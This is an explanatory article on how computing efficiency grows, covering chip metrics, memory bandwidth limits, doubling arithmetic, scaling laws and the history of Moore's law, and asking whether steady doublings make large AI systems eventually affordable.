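# Doubling Computing Efficiency and the Feasibility of AI Capabilities: The Argument, the Record and the Limits of Extrapolation

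## What is being doubled, and how doubling adds up

Computing efficiency is the amount of computation obtained per unit of a resource, such as a dollar, a joule of energy or a square millimetre of silicon. Engineers have raised it at a fairly regular pace for more than half a century. The best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which he first put at one year and later at two. From such trends, some writers infer that every AI system will eventually become feasible. If the hardware a system needs is too large to build today but halves in size at regular intervals, they argue, the system will in time fit in a data centre, then in a desktop machine, then in a phone.

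Anyone making that inference has to specify what is doubling, because "computing power" can refer to several quantities. These have grown at different rates, and some can increase while others stay the same.

### Chips, operations and models

A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on and off. A chip is a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, wired into circuits that store numbers or do arithmetic on them. (Strictly, the single piece of silicon is a die, and a product sold as one chip may contain several.) AI chips are processors built to do many simple calculations at the same time. The most widely used are NVIDIA's, which developed from graphics processors.

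The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is typically one addition or multiplication on numbers that the machine stores as a string of digits and an exponent. The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) also counts assigning a value to such a number. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. The two are easy to confuse in print. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses FLOPs for the count and FLOPS for the rate. "Compute" here always means the total number of operations that a job takes.

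Most current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions that contain adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a model means adjusting the parameters until the outputs fit a large body of data. Running the model (inference) means computing an output from a new input with the parameters fixed. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply this rule of thumb to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Its 15 trillion training tokens imply about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

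So anyone who claims that a system will "fit" on a machine has to say whether the machine will train the system or run it. NVIDIA rates its 2026 chip, Rubin, at 4 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one Rubin chip would need about 50 years to train that Llama model, but only 35 millionths of a second to do the arithmetic for a single token of output. Developers cut training to weeks by spreading it over thousands of chips, whereas users want a reply in seconds. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) makes this contrast central to its case for different hardware. The largest training run in a 2026 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 80 times as much as Llama's.

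### Several quantities under one name

Even transistor counts can be compared in two ways, per chip or per unit of area. NVIDIA (2024) listed 80 billion transistors for its Hopper generation, on 814 square millimetres of silicon, and 208 billion for the next generation, Blackwell, on just over 1,600. Transistors per chip rose 2.6-fold, but transistors per square millimetre rose only about 1.3-fold, because Blackwell joins two dies, each about as large as the printing equipment allows, and the pair counts as one chip. The count per chip also depends on whether it includes memory. Rubin has 336 billion transistors in its two-die processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and Wccftech reports another 2.5 trillion in the memory packaged with it.

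A chip's operations per second depend on how many bits (0s or 1s) it uses for each number. A 4-bit number is much less precise than a 16-bit or 64-bit one, but takes less memory to store and less work to multiply. NVIDIA's specifications for a single Rubin chip range from 50,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers down to 33 trillion on 64-bit numbers, a 1,500-fold difference. Comparing an old chip at 32 bits with a new one at 4 therefore combines the effects of better hardware and less precise arithmetic. When Epoch AI separated the two in its hardware database, raw operations per second had risen by only about 20% a year. Shorter number formats and circuits specialised for multiplying whole blocks of numbers provided further gains.

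Operations per dollar depend on market prices as well as engineering. A chip's price includes the seller's margin, so scarcity can hold this figure down even in a year when the engineering improved. Much of the money also buys parts other than the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while processor dies stayed near 13 or 14%. Operations per joule are unaffected by prices and equal FLOP/s per watt, since a watt is one joule per second.

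Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so a better training method improves it even on the same chips. Some researchers multiply physical compute by the algorithmic gain since a reference date and call the product effective compute. The price of using an AI model reflects all the gains described so far. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score had fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year for leading models, and attributed the fall to economic forces as well as to hardware and algorithms.

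Growth in one of these quantities therefore doesn't reliably indicate growth in another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* listing reports, in a finding from November 2026, that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The index used for the larger figure includes memory and the links between chips, which a count of operations leaves out.

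### Memory, bandwidth and heat

A model's parameters must be stored close to the arithmetic circuits, so the memory they need determines the smallest machine that can hold the model. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes. They fill 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The model also needs memory for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache adds 43 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 16 bits and a length of 128,000 tokens. Some designs use only part of their parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic but hardly any memory. Mixtral, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, but all of them must stay in memory, where they fill 93 gigabytes. For comparison, a module of the low-power memory that suits phones holds about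 16 gigabytes, a Rubin chip has 288, and a rack of 72 Rubin chips has 20,700.

A chip needs fast memory as well as enough of it to hold the parameters, because it must read every active parameter from memory for each token it produces. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory delivers per second, therefore limits how fast the chip can generate tokens. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs 140 billion operations per token. NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, can do these in 0.07 milliseconds at its peak rate of 1,979 trillion operations a second. Reading the model's 70 gigabytes of parameters at 3.35 terabytes a second takes 21 milliseconds, about 300 times as long.

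NVIDIA's H200 is in effect an H100 with only the memory changed. It has the same processor die but more and faster memory, as IFP, an American think tank, explains. The two chips have the same peak arithmetic rate, so measuring progress in FLOP/s would show no improvement. Yet the H200 runs a 70-billion-parameter model at up to 1.9 times the speed of the H100, according to an NVIDIA product brief cited in GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*.

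Engineers describe this with the roofline model, in which a chip's attainable speed is the lower of its peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations done per byte read. The H100 has to do about 590 operations per byte to keep its 8-bit circuits busy, but generating a reply for one user involves only about two. Data centres narrow the gap by serving many users in a batch, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. A phone can't do this because it has only one user. Training and the first pass over a user's prompt process many tokens at once, so arithmetic is usually the limit there. Another limit is latency, the delay before requested data arrives, which according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* has not improved at all while bandwidth has risen two- or threefold with each chip generation.

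An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. Much of it is used to move data. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for fetching 64 bits from external memory, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. Those values come from an old manufacturing process, so only the rough size of the gap is reliable.

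The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. By Ma and Patterson's ballpark figures, one stack of data-centre memory holds 48 gigabytes, delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second and draws 40 watts. That is enough bandwidth for at most 47 tokens a second. Three low-power modules also hold 48 gigabytes and together draw only 9 watts, but they deliver 153 gigabytes a second, enough for about 4 tokens a second. A hand-held phone can shed only a few watts of heat, so the first arrangement is unworkable and the second is slow and still too hot. Smaller transistors in the arithmetic circuits would not change either result. Designers can stack processor and memory vertically to shorten the path between them, but Ma and Patterson note that a stack has less surface to cool. One remedy they suggest is to run the processor more slowly.

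### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity doubles every D years, then in t years it doubles t/D times, and

growth factor = 2^(t/D).

University of Maryland (2007) teaching material shows how to calculate a doubling time from two measurements. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the later value divided by the earlier one. The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings.

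Authors report the same growth in different units. If the doubling time is D years, the yearly growth factor is 2^(1/D), and the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year is about 0.30/D. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at 5-fold a year, or equivalently a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Even specialists make conversion errors. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips pairs a 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency with a doubling time of 2.7 years, but 40% a year doubles in 2.1 years, and 2.7 years would correspond to 29%. An earlier page, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), gives a doubling time of two years, which matches the 40% rate.

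| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.00 | 0.60 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 0.20 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 0.15 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 36 months | 1.26 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 |

(Growth figures are rounded.)

The doubling time is in the exponent, so the effect of a small error in it grows exponentially. Over 20 years, a quantity grows by a factor of about 1,000 if it doubles every 24 months and about 10,000 if it doubles every 18 months. Over 40 years, the two results differ by a factor of about 100. Forecasts of feasibility usually start with the size of a gap and estimate when it will close. A system that needs a million times more computation per dollar than anyone can buy today is about 20 doublings away,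 which would take 30 years at 18 months per doubling and 40 years at 24.

Real hardware shows how modest differences in growth rate compound into large gaps. Gholami and colleagues measured growth every two years of 3.0-fold for the peak arithmetic rate of server chips, 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Over 20 years, those rates compound to roughly 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. This is why a chip can spend 21 milliseconds reading from memory for every 0.07 milliseconds it spends calculating.

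Independent gains multiply, so their doublings per year add. If operations per dollar double every 24 months, that is half a doubling a year. If the compute needed for a fixed result also halves every 8 months, that adds one and a half doublings, for a total of two a year, and the cost of the fixed result halves every six months. The 8-month figure is Epoch AI's pace for training, as quoted in the forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Growth in spending adds doublings in the same way. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of leading training runs rises 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the 5-fold annual growth in training compute on the same page, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023.

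The same rule explains how analysts can divide growth into percentages. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that credits 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, about 33% to longer training and about 27% to better chips. These percentages add up to 100 only if they are shares of the doublings. Better chips therefore supplied about a quarter of the doublings, and the rest came from buying more chips and training for longer. A forecaster who treats the whole trend as a gain in efficiency will expect the same system to shrink far faster than it can.

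Gains can be multiplied together only if they do not overlap. The move to 4-bit numbers raises a chip's rated speed, but it depends on methods that let a model tolerate such coarse numbers, so listing it under both hardware and algorithms counts one improvement twice. Each gain must also ease the system's bottleneck. Doubling the H100's arithmetic rate would cut the time spent on arithmetic from 0.07 milliseconds to 0.035, but the 21 milliseconds spent reading from memory would not change.

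## The argument that repeated doublings make impossible systems possible

The inference from steady doubling to eventual feasibility has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A given capability needs a finite amount of effective compute, R.
2. A given buyer can afford a smaller amount, B, today.
3. Computing efficiency doubles every D years, so the same budget buys twice as much effective compute.
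4. Therefore the buyer can afford the capability after D × log2(R/B) years.

The conclusion follows, and it is persuasive because the number of doublings needed grows only with the logarithm of R, so even a system a billion times too expensive is only about 30 doublings away. To argue that cost makes such a system impossible, a critic has to show that R is infinite or that the doublings will stop before the system becomes affordable.

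The same reasoning applies to volume and power, with litres or watts in place of dollars. Suppose a machine fills a hall of 1,000 cubic metres and draws a megawatt. After ten doublings in operations per second per litre and per watt, an equally fast machine fits in a one-cubic-metre cabinet and draws about a kilowatt. A phone has a volume of roughly 0.1 litres and can shed perhaps 4 watts of heat, so shrinking the cabinet to a phone requires another 13 doublings for volume and 8 for power. At one doubling every two years, the cabinet is possible after 20 years and the phone about 27 years later. These efficiencies may improve at different rates, and each machine is possible only once all of them have reached their targets.

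*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) cites a desktop computer built around NVIDIA's GB10 chip as a sign that this shrinking is under way. It also cites NVIDIA's statement that the energy efficiency of running AI models rose 45,000-fold in eight years, which would be a doubling about every six months. But the 40% yearly gain that Epoch AI measured for AI chips compounds to only 15-fold over eight years, so most of NVIDIA's figure must come from other sources, such as shorter number formats and better software.

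### A system 1,024 times too large

Take a system that needs 1,024 times as much effective compute as its buyer can afford. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the gap is ten doublings. How long they take depends on two rates, which add:

| Operations per dollar double every | Compute needed halves every | Doublings per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | never | 0.5 | 20 |
| 2 years | 8 months | 2 | 5 |
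| 4 years | 8 months | 1.75 | 5.7 |
| 4 years | never | 0.25 | 40 |

The five-year forecast depends mostly on algorithms, which supply three quarters of its ten doublings. Halving the pace of hardware progress would delay the system by less than nine months if algorithms kept improving, but by 20 years if they did not improve at all. If algorithms improved for two years and then stopped, four doublings would be done and the other six would take 12 years of hardware progress, for a total of 14 years.

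The third row probably understates the harm from slower hardware, because it treats the two rates as independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic innovations save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. A developer whose hardware stopped growing would gain less from such methods. Davidson expects the resulting drag on progress to be small, but this expectation rests on a guess about how AI companies measure their algorithmic gains.

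### What more compute buys

The argument so far takes R as given. To connect compute with what a model can do, researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. The usual measure of a language model is its loss, or prediction error, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form, here with κ for the exponent:

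loss = floor + A × C^(−κ).

C is compute and A is a constant. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible error, the part that more compute can remove. Because κ is small for language models, multiplying compute by a large factor removes only a modest part of the reducible error, which is what people mean by diminishing returns. The textbook also warns that such a law is an empirical model that holds only locally, and that its slope differs between experimental regimes.

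Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, builds on this law by asking what C stands for. Lu's answer is "logical compute", the work that a plain reference version of the model would involve, with every parameter active and every number stored at the same precision. The physical burden is the energy that a real system uses to deliver that work:

power × time = logical compute / efficiency.

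Efficiency in this equation means logical operations per joule, and Lu splits it into four factors that multiply to give the total. Silicon efficiency covers the chips and the energy spent on memory. Numerical efficiency comes from shorter number formats, and architectural efficiency comes from designs that use only part of the model for each token. Systems efficiency covers the software and scheduling that keep chips busy. Lu calls the split "only heuristic" because the factors interact strongly.

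The separation is useful because it stops engineers from redefining compute every time they find a shortcut. Mixtral uses only part of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, so on Lu's accounting it delivers 3.6 times as much logical compute as the arithmetic it performs. But this is a real 3.6-fold gain only if, as the accounting implicitly assumes, Mixtral predicts text as well as a model that uses all 46.7 billion. If it predicted only as well as an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters, the gain would be 2.3-fold. The four factors also omit training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found in small-scale experiments that better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold for better models.

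### Error over time

Lu then adds a clock. Let β be the number of efficiency doublings per year, so that efficiency after t years is 2^(βt) times its starting value. A developer with a constant yearly energy budget obtains logical compute at a rate that grows by the same factor. Adding it up from the start to year t gives (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2), measured in units of the first year's compute at the starting efficiency. Lu adds one more unit for the compute already spent at the start and puts the total into the scaling law:

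X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−κ).

X(t) is the share of the original reducible error that remains. With no efficiency gains (β = 0), the expression in the outer brackets becomes 1 + t, since the developer simply adds an equal amount of compute each year. Lu uses κ = 0.063, which gives these results:

| Efficiency doublings per year (β) | Total compute after 10 years, relative to the start | Reducible error left after 10 years | Years until half is left |
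|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.86 | 60,000 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 0.75 | 29 |
| 0.75 | 347 | 0.69 | 20 |
| 2 | 756,000 | 0.43 | 8 |

The 0.5 row is the traditional pace of Moore's law. The 0.75 row is a doubling every 16 months, an older estimate of algorithmic progress in image recognition that Lu borrows. The last row uses the two doublings a year from the worked example. At this κ, one doubling of compute removes about 4% of the reducible error. Halving the error takes about 16 doublings, or 60,000 times the compute, so progress on a fixed budget more or less stops without gains in efficiency.

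The formula overstates progress in one respect, because it counts ten years of compute as if it had all gone into a single model. With β = 0.5, the total grows 90-fold, but a year's worth of compute at the final rate is only 32 times the starting amount. A model trained from scratch on that year's compute would have 0.80 of the reducible error left, compared with 0.75 for one trained on the pooled total. With β = 0, it would be no better than the first model. Lu's earlier paper defends the pooling by arguing that developers reuse old models and refine their data from one release to the next. That is partly true, but old training runs do not carry over in full.

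The choice of κ matters more, and Lu gives no derivation for 0.063. In the 2026 paper, κ is the product of two other exponents, one for the number of parameters and one for the amount of data, divided by their sum. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, give an exponent of about 1/3 for the "Chinchilla" law, the version with a floor that Lu starts from. If both exponents have that value, κ is 1/6. Halving the reducible error then takes six doublings instead of 16, and 0.47 of it remains after ten years at β = 0.5, instead of 0.75.

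Researchers disagree about which kind of exponent to trust. Succi and colleagues report that published exponents typically lie between 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources, which they consider unsustainable. Their critics answer that the exponents are so small because the fits ignore the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of resources can remove. Succi and colleagues reply that accounting for the floor doesn't make scaling sustainable, because as the reducible part shrinks, the floor makes up most of what remains and the total loss barely moves. They are right about the total, but someone who wants a particular ability should care about the reducible part. With the larger exponent, reducing that part would take far fewer resources than Lu's table suggests.

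Lu's 2025 paper used a simpler equation with κ = 0.048 and no floor. In its main example, a developer runs 100,000 chips for a year and wants to lower the loss from 1.0 to 0.68. Without efficiency gains, this would take about 3,000 times the compute, meaning 300 million chips for one year or the original chips for 3,000 years. If efficiency doubled every two years, the original chips would need about 20 years. A developer with 150,000 chips and two doublings a year would reach 0.68 in about five years, as would one with only 10,000 chips and three doublings a year. Lu uses this comparison to argue for investing in efficiency rather than more chips. Lu describes the outcome as a best case because it assumes that developers always balance model size and data correctly. Leaving out the floor is a more serious problem, because if the floor for that text is above 0.68, even 300 million chips would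 never reach the target.

### How much compute a capability needs

The 2026 version of the law shows how the first premise can fail. The compute needed to reach a target loss grows as (target − floor)^(−1/κ). With κ = 0.063, halving the remaining distance to the floor multiplies the requirement by 60,000, and for a target at or below the floor there is no finite R. Some goals also depend on things computation alone can't supply, such as the results of experiments nobody has run.

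More often R is finite but unknown. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). With Lu's κ, that reduction takes 17 times as much compute if the floor is zero and about 1,400 times as much if the floor is 0.5. Both floors are invented for illustration, but they show how strongly an estimate of R depends on the floor, which is hard to measure.

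Outsiders can misjudge R even for existing systems. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less.

The number of doublings required depends on the logarithm of R, which makes the argument less sensitive to errors in R. A tenfold error changes the number by 3.3, which is 6.6 years at one doubling every two years and 1.7 years at two doublings a year. Some forecasters have based R on estimates of the human brain's computing power, which differ by many factors of ten.

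R is not fixed either. Magic, an AI developer, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the loss of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, a gain of between five and six doublings with no change in chips. The saving varied with the test material, from 45-fold on research papers and 48-fold on code to 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. A better training recipe lowers the logical compute needed to reach a given loss, whereas in Lu's framework that requirement is constant and the gains come from meeting it more efficiently.

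R rises for a buyer who wants to keep up with the leading systems. Training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year, or 2.3 doublings, while chips improving at the traditional pace increase the compute a fixed budget can buy by only half a doubling a year. Better algorithms are available to both the buyer and the developers of leading systems, so the buyer falls nearly two doublings further behind every year. The argument works for a fixed level of ability, but it does not show that everyone will soon own "the best AI".

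### Whether lower error brings the ability

Although buyers don't want low prediction error for its own sake, Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it is the right thing to watch, because most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that prediction error can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict. But prediction error doesn't measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward successful answers.

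Models that differ in their later training can have the same loss but very different abilities, and a model with lower loss can be less capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's figures, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at the same loss of about 0.904, although they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

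This makes Lu's formula a poor guide to when capabilities will arrive, but it doesn't weaken the broader argument, since it suggests that some abilities need less compute than their pretraining loss would imply. It does mean that D depends on what one measures. The May 2025 essay *What's going on with AI progress and trends* guesses that algorithmic progress raised effective compute about 4.5-fold per year overall, but somewhat less than 3-fold when measured by loss alone. These rates correspond to doubling times of about five and a half months and more than seven and a half months, respectively.

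Whether returns look poor also depends on the scale used to measure them. With κ = 0.063, the ten doublings in the worked example increase compute about a thousandfold but remove only 35% of the reducible error. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates that each tenfold increase adds about one standard deviation of human ability. On that estimate, the same thousandfold increase would add three standard deviations, enough to lift a median test-taker into the top 0.2%. The estimate has wide error bars and relies on a few exam and contest results. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no available measure, including prediction error, has evenly spaced units of ability.

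For this reason, a flattening curve is weak evidence of a limit. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates that a tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning exam. But a score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten near the top, even if the models' underlying ability keeps improving. Pretraining loss at OpenAI has since started falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

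A sevenfold jump does not look much like Lu's smooth curve. One explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed research and the extra compute almost at once. If so, neither slope is a good estimate of the underlying pace, and a forecaster who measured D in 2025 would have erred in the opposite direction from one who measured it in mid-2026.

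### The slowest component

The third premise treats efficiency as one number, but memory bandwidth has grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed. Constantin's 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff* puts the growth in bandwidth for ordinary memory at 30-fold in 20 years.

Suppose the system in the worked example spends 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% on reading memory. Arithmetic speed doubles every two years, and memory bandwidth grows 30-fold every 20 years. After 20 years, arithmetic is 1,024 times faster, but the system is only about 240 times faster because reading memory now takes up most of the time. The system takes about 28 years to become 1,024 times faster. If reading memory takes nearly all the time from the start, as when a chip generates text for one user, the same speedup takes about 41 years.

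Constantin used this kind of reasoning to calculate that, if bandwidth were the limit and training runs could not become much longer, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. GPT-5 would then arrive in 2040, but OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. The essay also listed several possible ways around the limit, including stacked memory with wider connections and algorithms that read memory less often. A bottleneck limits the performance of a given design, but engineers can also use it to decide what to improve next, so projecting the slowest component forward unchanged can be as misleading as projecting the fastest.

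### Needed doublings and actual doublings

Lu's title says that continued scaling *requires* repeated doublings, meaning that efficiency has to keep compounding if developers want error to keep falling at a useful rate on a roughly constant budget. The fourth step of the argument depends on the stronger claim that the doublings will occur. No scaling law can establish this, because a scaling law relates error to compute and contains no information about next year's chips.

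Even the weaker claim depends on a constant budget. The cost of leading training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, so higher spending alone provides 1.8 doublings a year. While that lasts, error can fall without any gain in efficiency. Lu acknowledges that larger clusters and power budgets can contribute. Efficiency gains become strictly necessary only when spending levels off.

Lu draws on history to argue that the doublings AI needs will happen. In Lu's account, Moore's law was an expectation around which an industry organised its investment, rather than a theorem, and the rising cost of scaling now gives AI developers a similar reason to look for savings. Some recent trends have been at least as fast as Moore's law, though Lu concedes that AI has no single agreed pace. A strong incentive makes further doublings more likely but cannot guarantee them. Succi and colleagues start from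 similarly small exponents and conclude that the field needs a different approach, because the present one will become too expensive to continue.

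## What happened to transistor counts, speed and energy use since 1959

Moore's law began as a short article in the trade magazine *Electronics* in April 1965, written by Gordon Moore, then head of research at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum, he had written an earlier version as an internal document to encourage Fairchild's customers to use its most advanced chips in their computers. So the first statement of the trend was partly a sales argument, and it rested on very little data.

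### The forecast of 1965

Moore's graph had five unlabelled points. Decades later, with the help of an old memo, Laws worked out which Fairchild products they represented (*Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, 2019). EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives the component counts as 1 in 1959, 7 in 1962, 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965. The 18 is inferred from the point's height on the graph. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks discounts the first point because it is a single transistor, not an integrated circuit.

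Those four points fit yearly doubling well. From 1962 to 1965 the count rose 8.3-fold, or one doubling every 0.98 years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, extended the line another ten years, to 65,000 components by 1975. Starting from one component in 1959, 16 yearly doublings give 65,536.

The graph showed the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, rather than the largest number anyone could put on a chip. Components included resistors and diodes as well as transistors. In a simple circuit, adding components makes each one cheaper, because they share the same piece of silicon and package. But every added component is another chance for a defect to ruin the whole circuit, so the yield, the share of circuits that work, falls. Beyond some number of components, the losses from defects outweigh the savings from sharing, and the cost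 per component rises.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose making and packaging a circuit costs $10 regardless of its size, and each component has a 2% chance of a fatal defect. With 10 components, 82% of the circuits work and each working component costs $1.22. With 50 components, only 36% work, but the cost per component falls to 55 cents. With 200, fewer than 2% work and the cost per component rises to $2.84. The cost per component is lowest at about 50 components, which was Moore's figure for 1965. If engineers reduce the defect rate to 0.1%, the lowest cost is under 3 cents per component, at about 1,000 components. Moore expected that size to have the lowest cost per component by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 level.

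Moore did not need smaller transistors to reach 65,000 components on a chip. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, and at that spacing that many components would take up about a quarter of a square inch. Manufacturers still had to pack them without wasting space and raise the yield, but Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to either and thought engineering effort would be enough. On heat, he argued that a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every source of heat, and that smaller structures can run faster at the same power per unit area.

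### The revision of 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, could report that complexity had roughly doubled every year. His example for 1975 was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he divided the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Converting them into doublings shows how much each one contributed:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
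|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.7 | 42% |

Moore calculated the last factor by dividing the total by the other two and attributed it to better design, so any error in those two carried over into it. He could still point to real changes in design. Designers had been giving more of each chip's surface to components and less to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components from each other. The memory chip in his example, a charge-coupled device, needed no contacts to the individual components inside its array.

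This also meant that the largest source of growth was nearly used up, because designers can't gain much space by rearranging components that already cover almost the whole surface. Moore thought that better packing could add at most another factor of four, and he saw no reason for the other two trends to slow. Together, larger dies and finer lines had provided 0.58 doublings a year, or one every 1.7 years. He suggested that the pace might slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965* connects the slower forecast with newer data that included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips, but Moore's paper gives only the packing argument.

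Moore's forecast of 65,000 components had come true, but not in the way he described in 1965. Lines had narrowed from 25 micrometres to 5, and dies were much smaller than a quarter of a square inch. Moore expected dies to be only about 0.09 square inches even in 1980.

He also forecast chips with several million components within ten years. Processors took longer to reach that number. By the museum's count, an Intel Pentium had nearly 5 million transistors in 1995.

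Moore gave two doubling times for transistor counts, one year and two years. The popular figure of 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive who reasoned in 1975 that chip performance would double in that time because new chips would have more transistors and each transistor would be faster. Doubling every 18 months means growing about 2.5-fold in two years, with a factor of 2 coming from the number of transistors and about 1.26 from their speed. Applying House's figure to transistor counts alone therefore overestimates their growth.

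### Fifty years of transistor counts

The simplest check is to compare an early chip with a recent one. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion. That is about 27 doublings in 55 years, or one every 2.03 years, almost exactly the pace Moore predicted in 1975. But this compares a small calculator chip with a two-die AI processor that is among the largest products on the market. Using a laptop processor as the endpoint would give a slower rate.

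Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, published a more careful test in October 2026. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) plots transistors per chip from 1975 to 2025 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Each point is the geometric mean for one year's chips. A geometric mean averages the logarithms, so one giant chip can't dominate the result. For three chips with 1, 10 and 100 billion transistors, it is 10 billion, whereas the ordinary average is 37 billion. The chart also shows a regression line fitted to the whole period and a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

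The data come from a database that Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began about five years earlier and later merged with work by Neil Thompson's group at MIT. It covers graphics processors as well as CPUs, and MIT opened it to the public on 17 November (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

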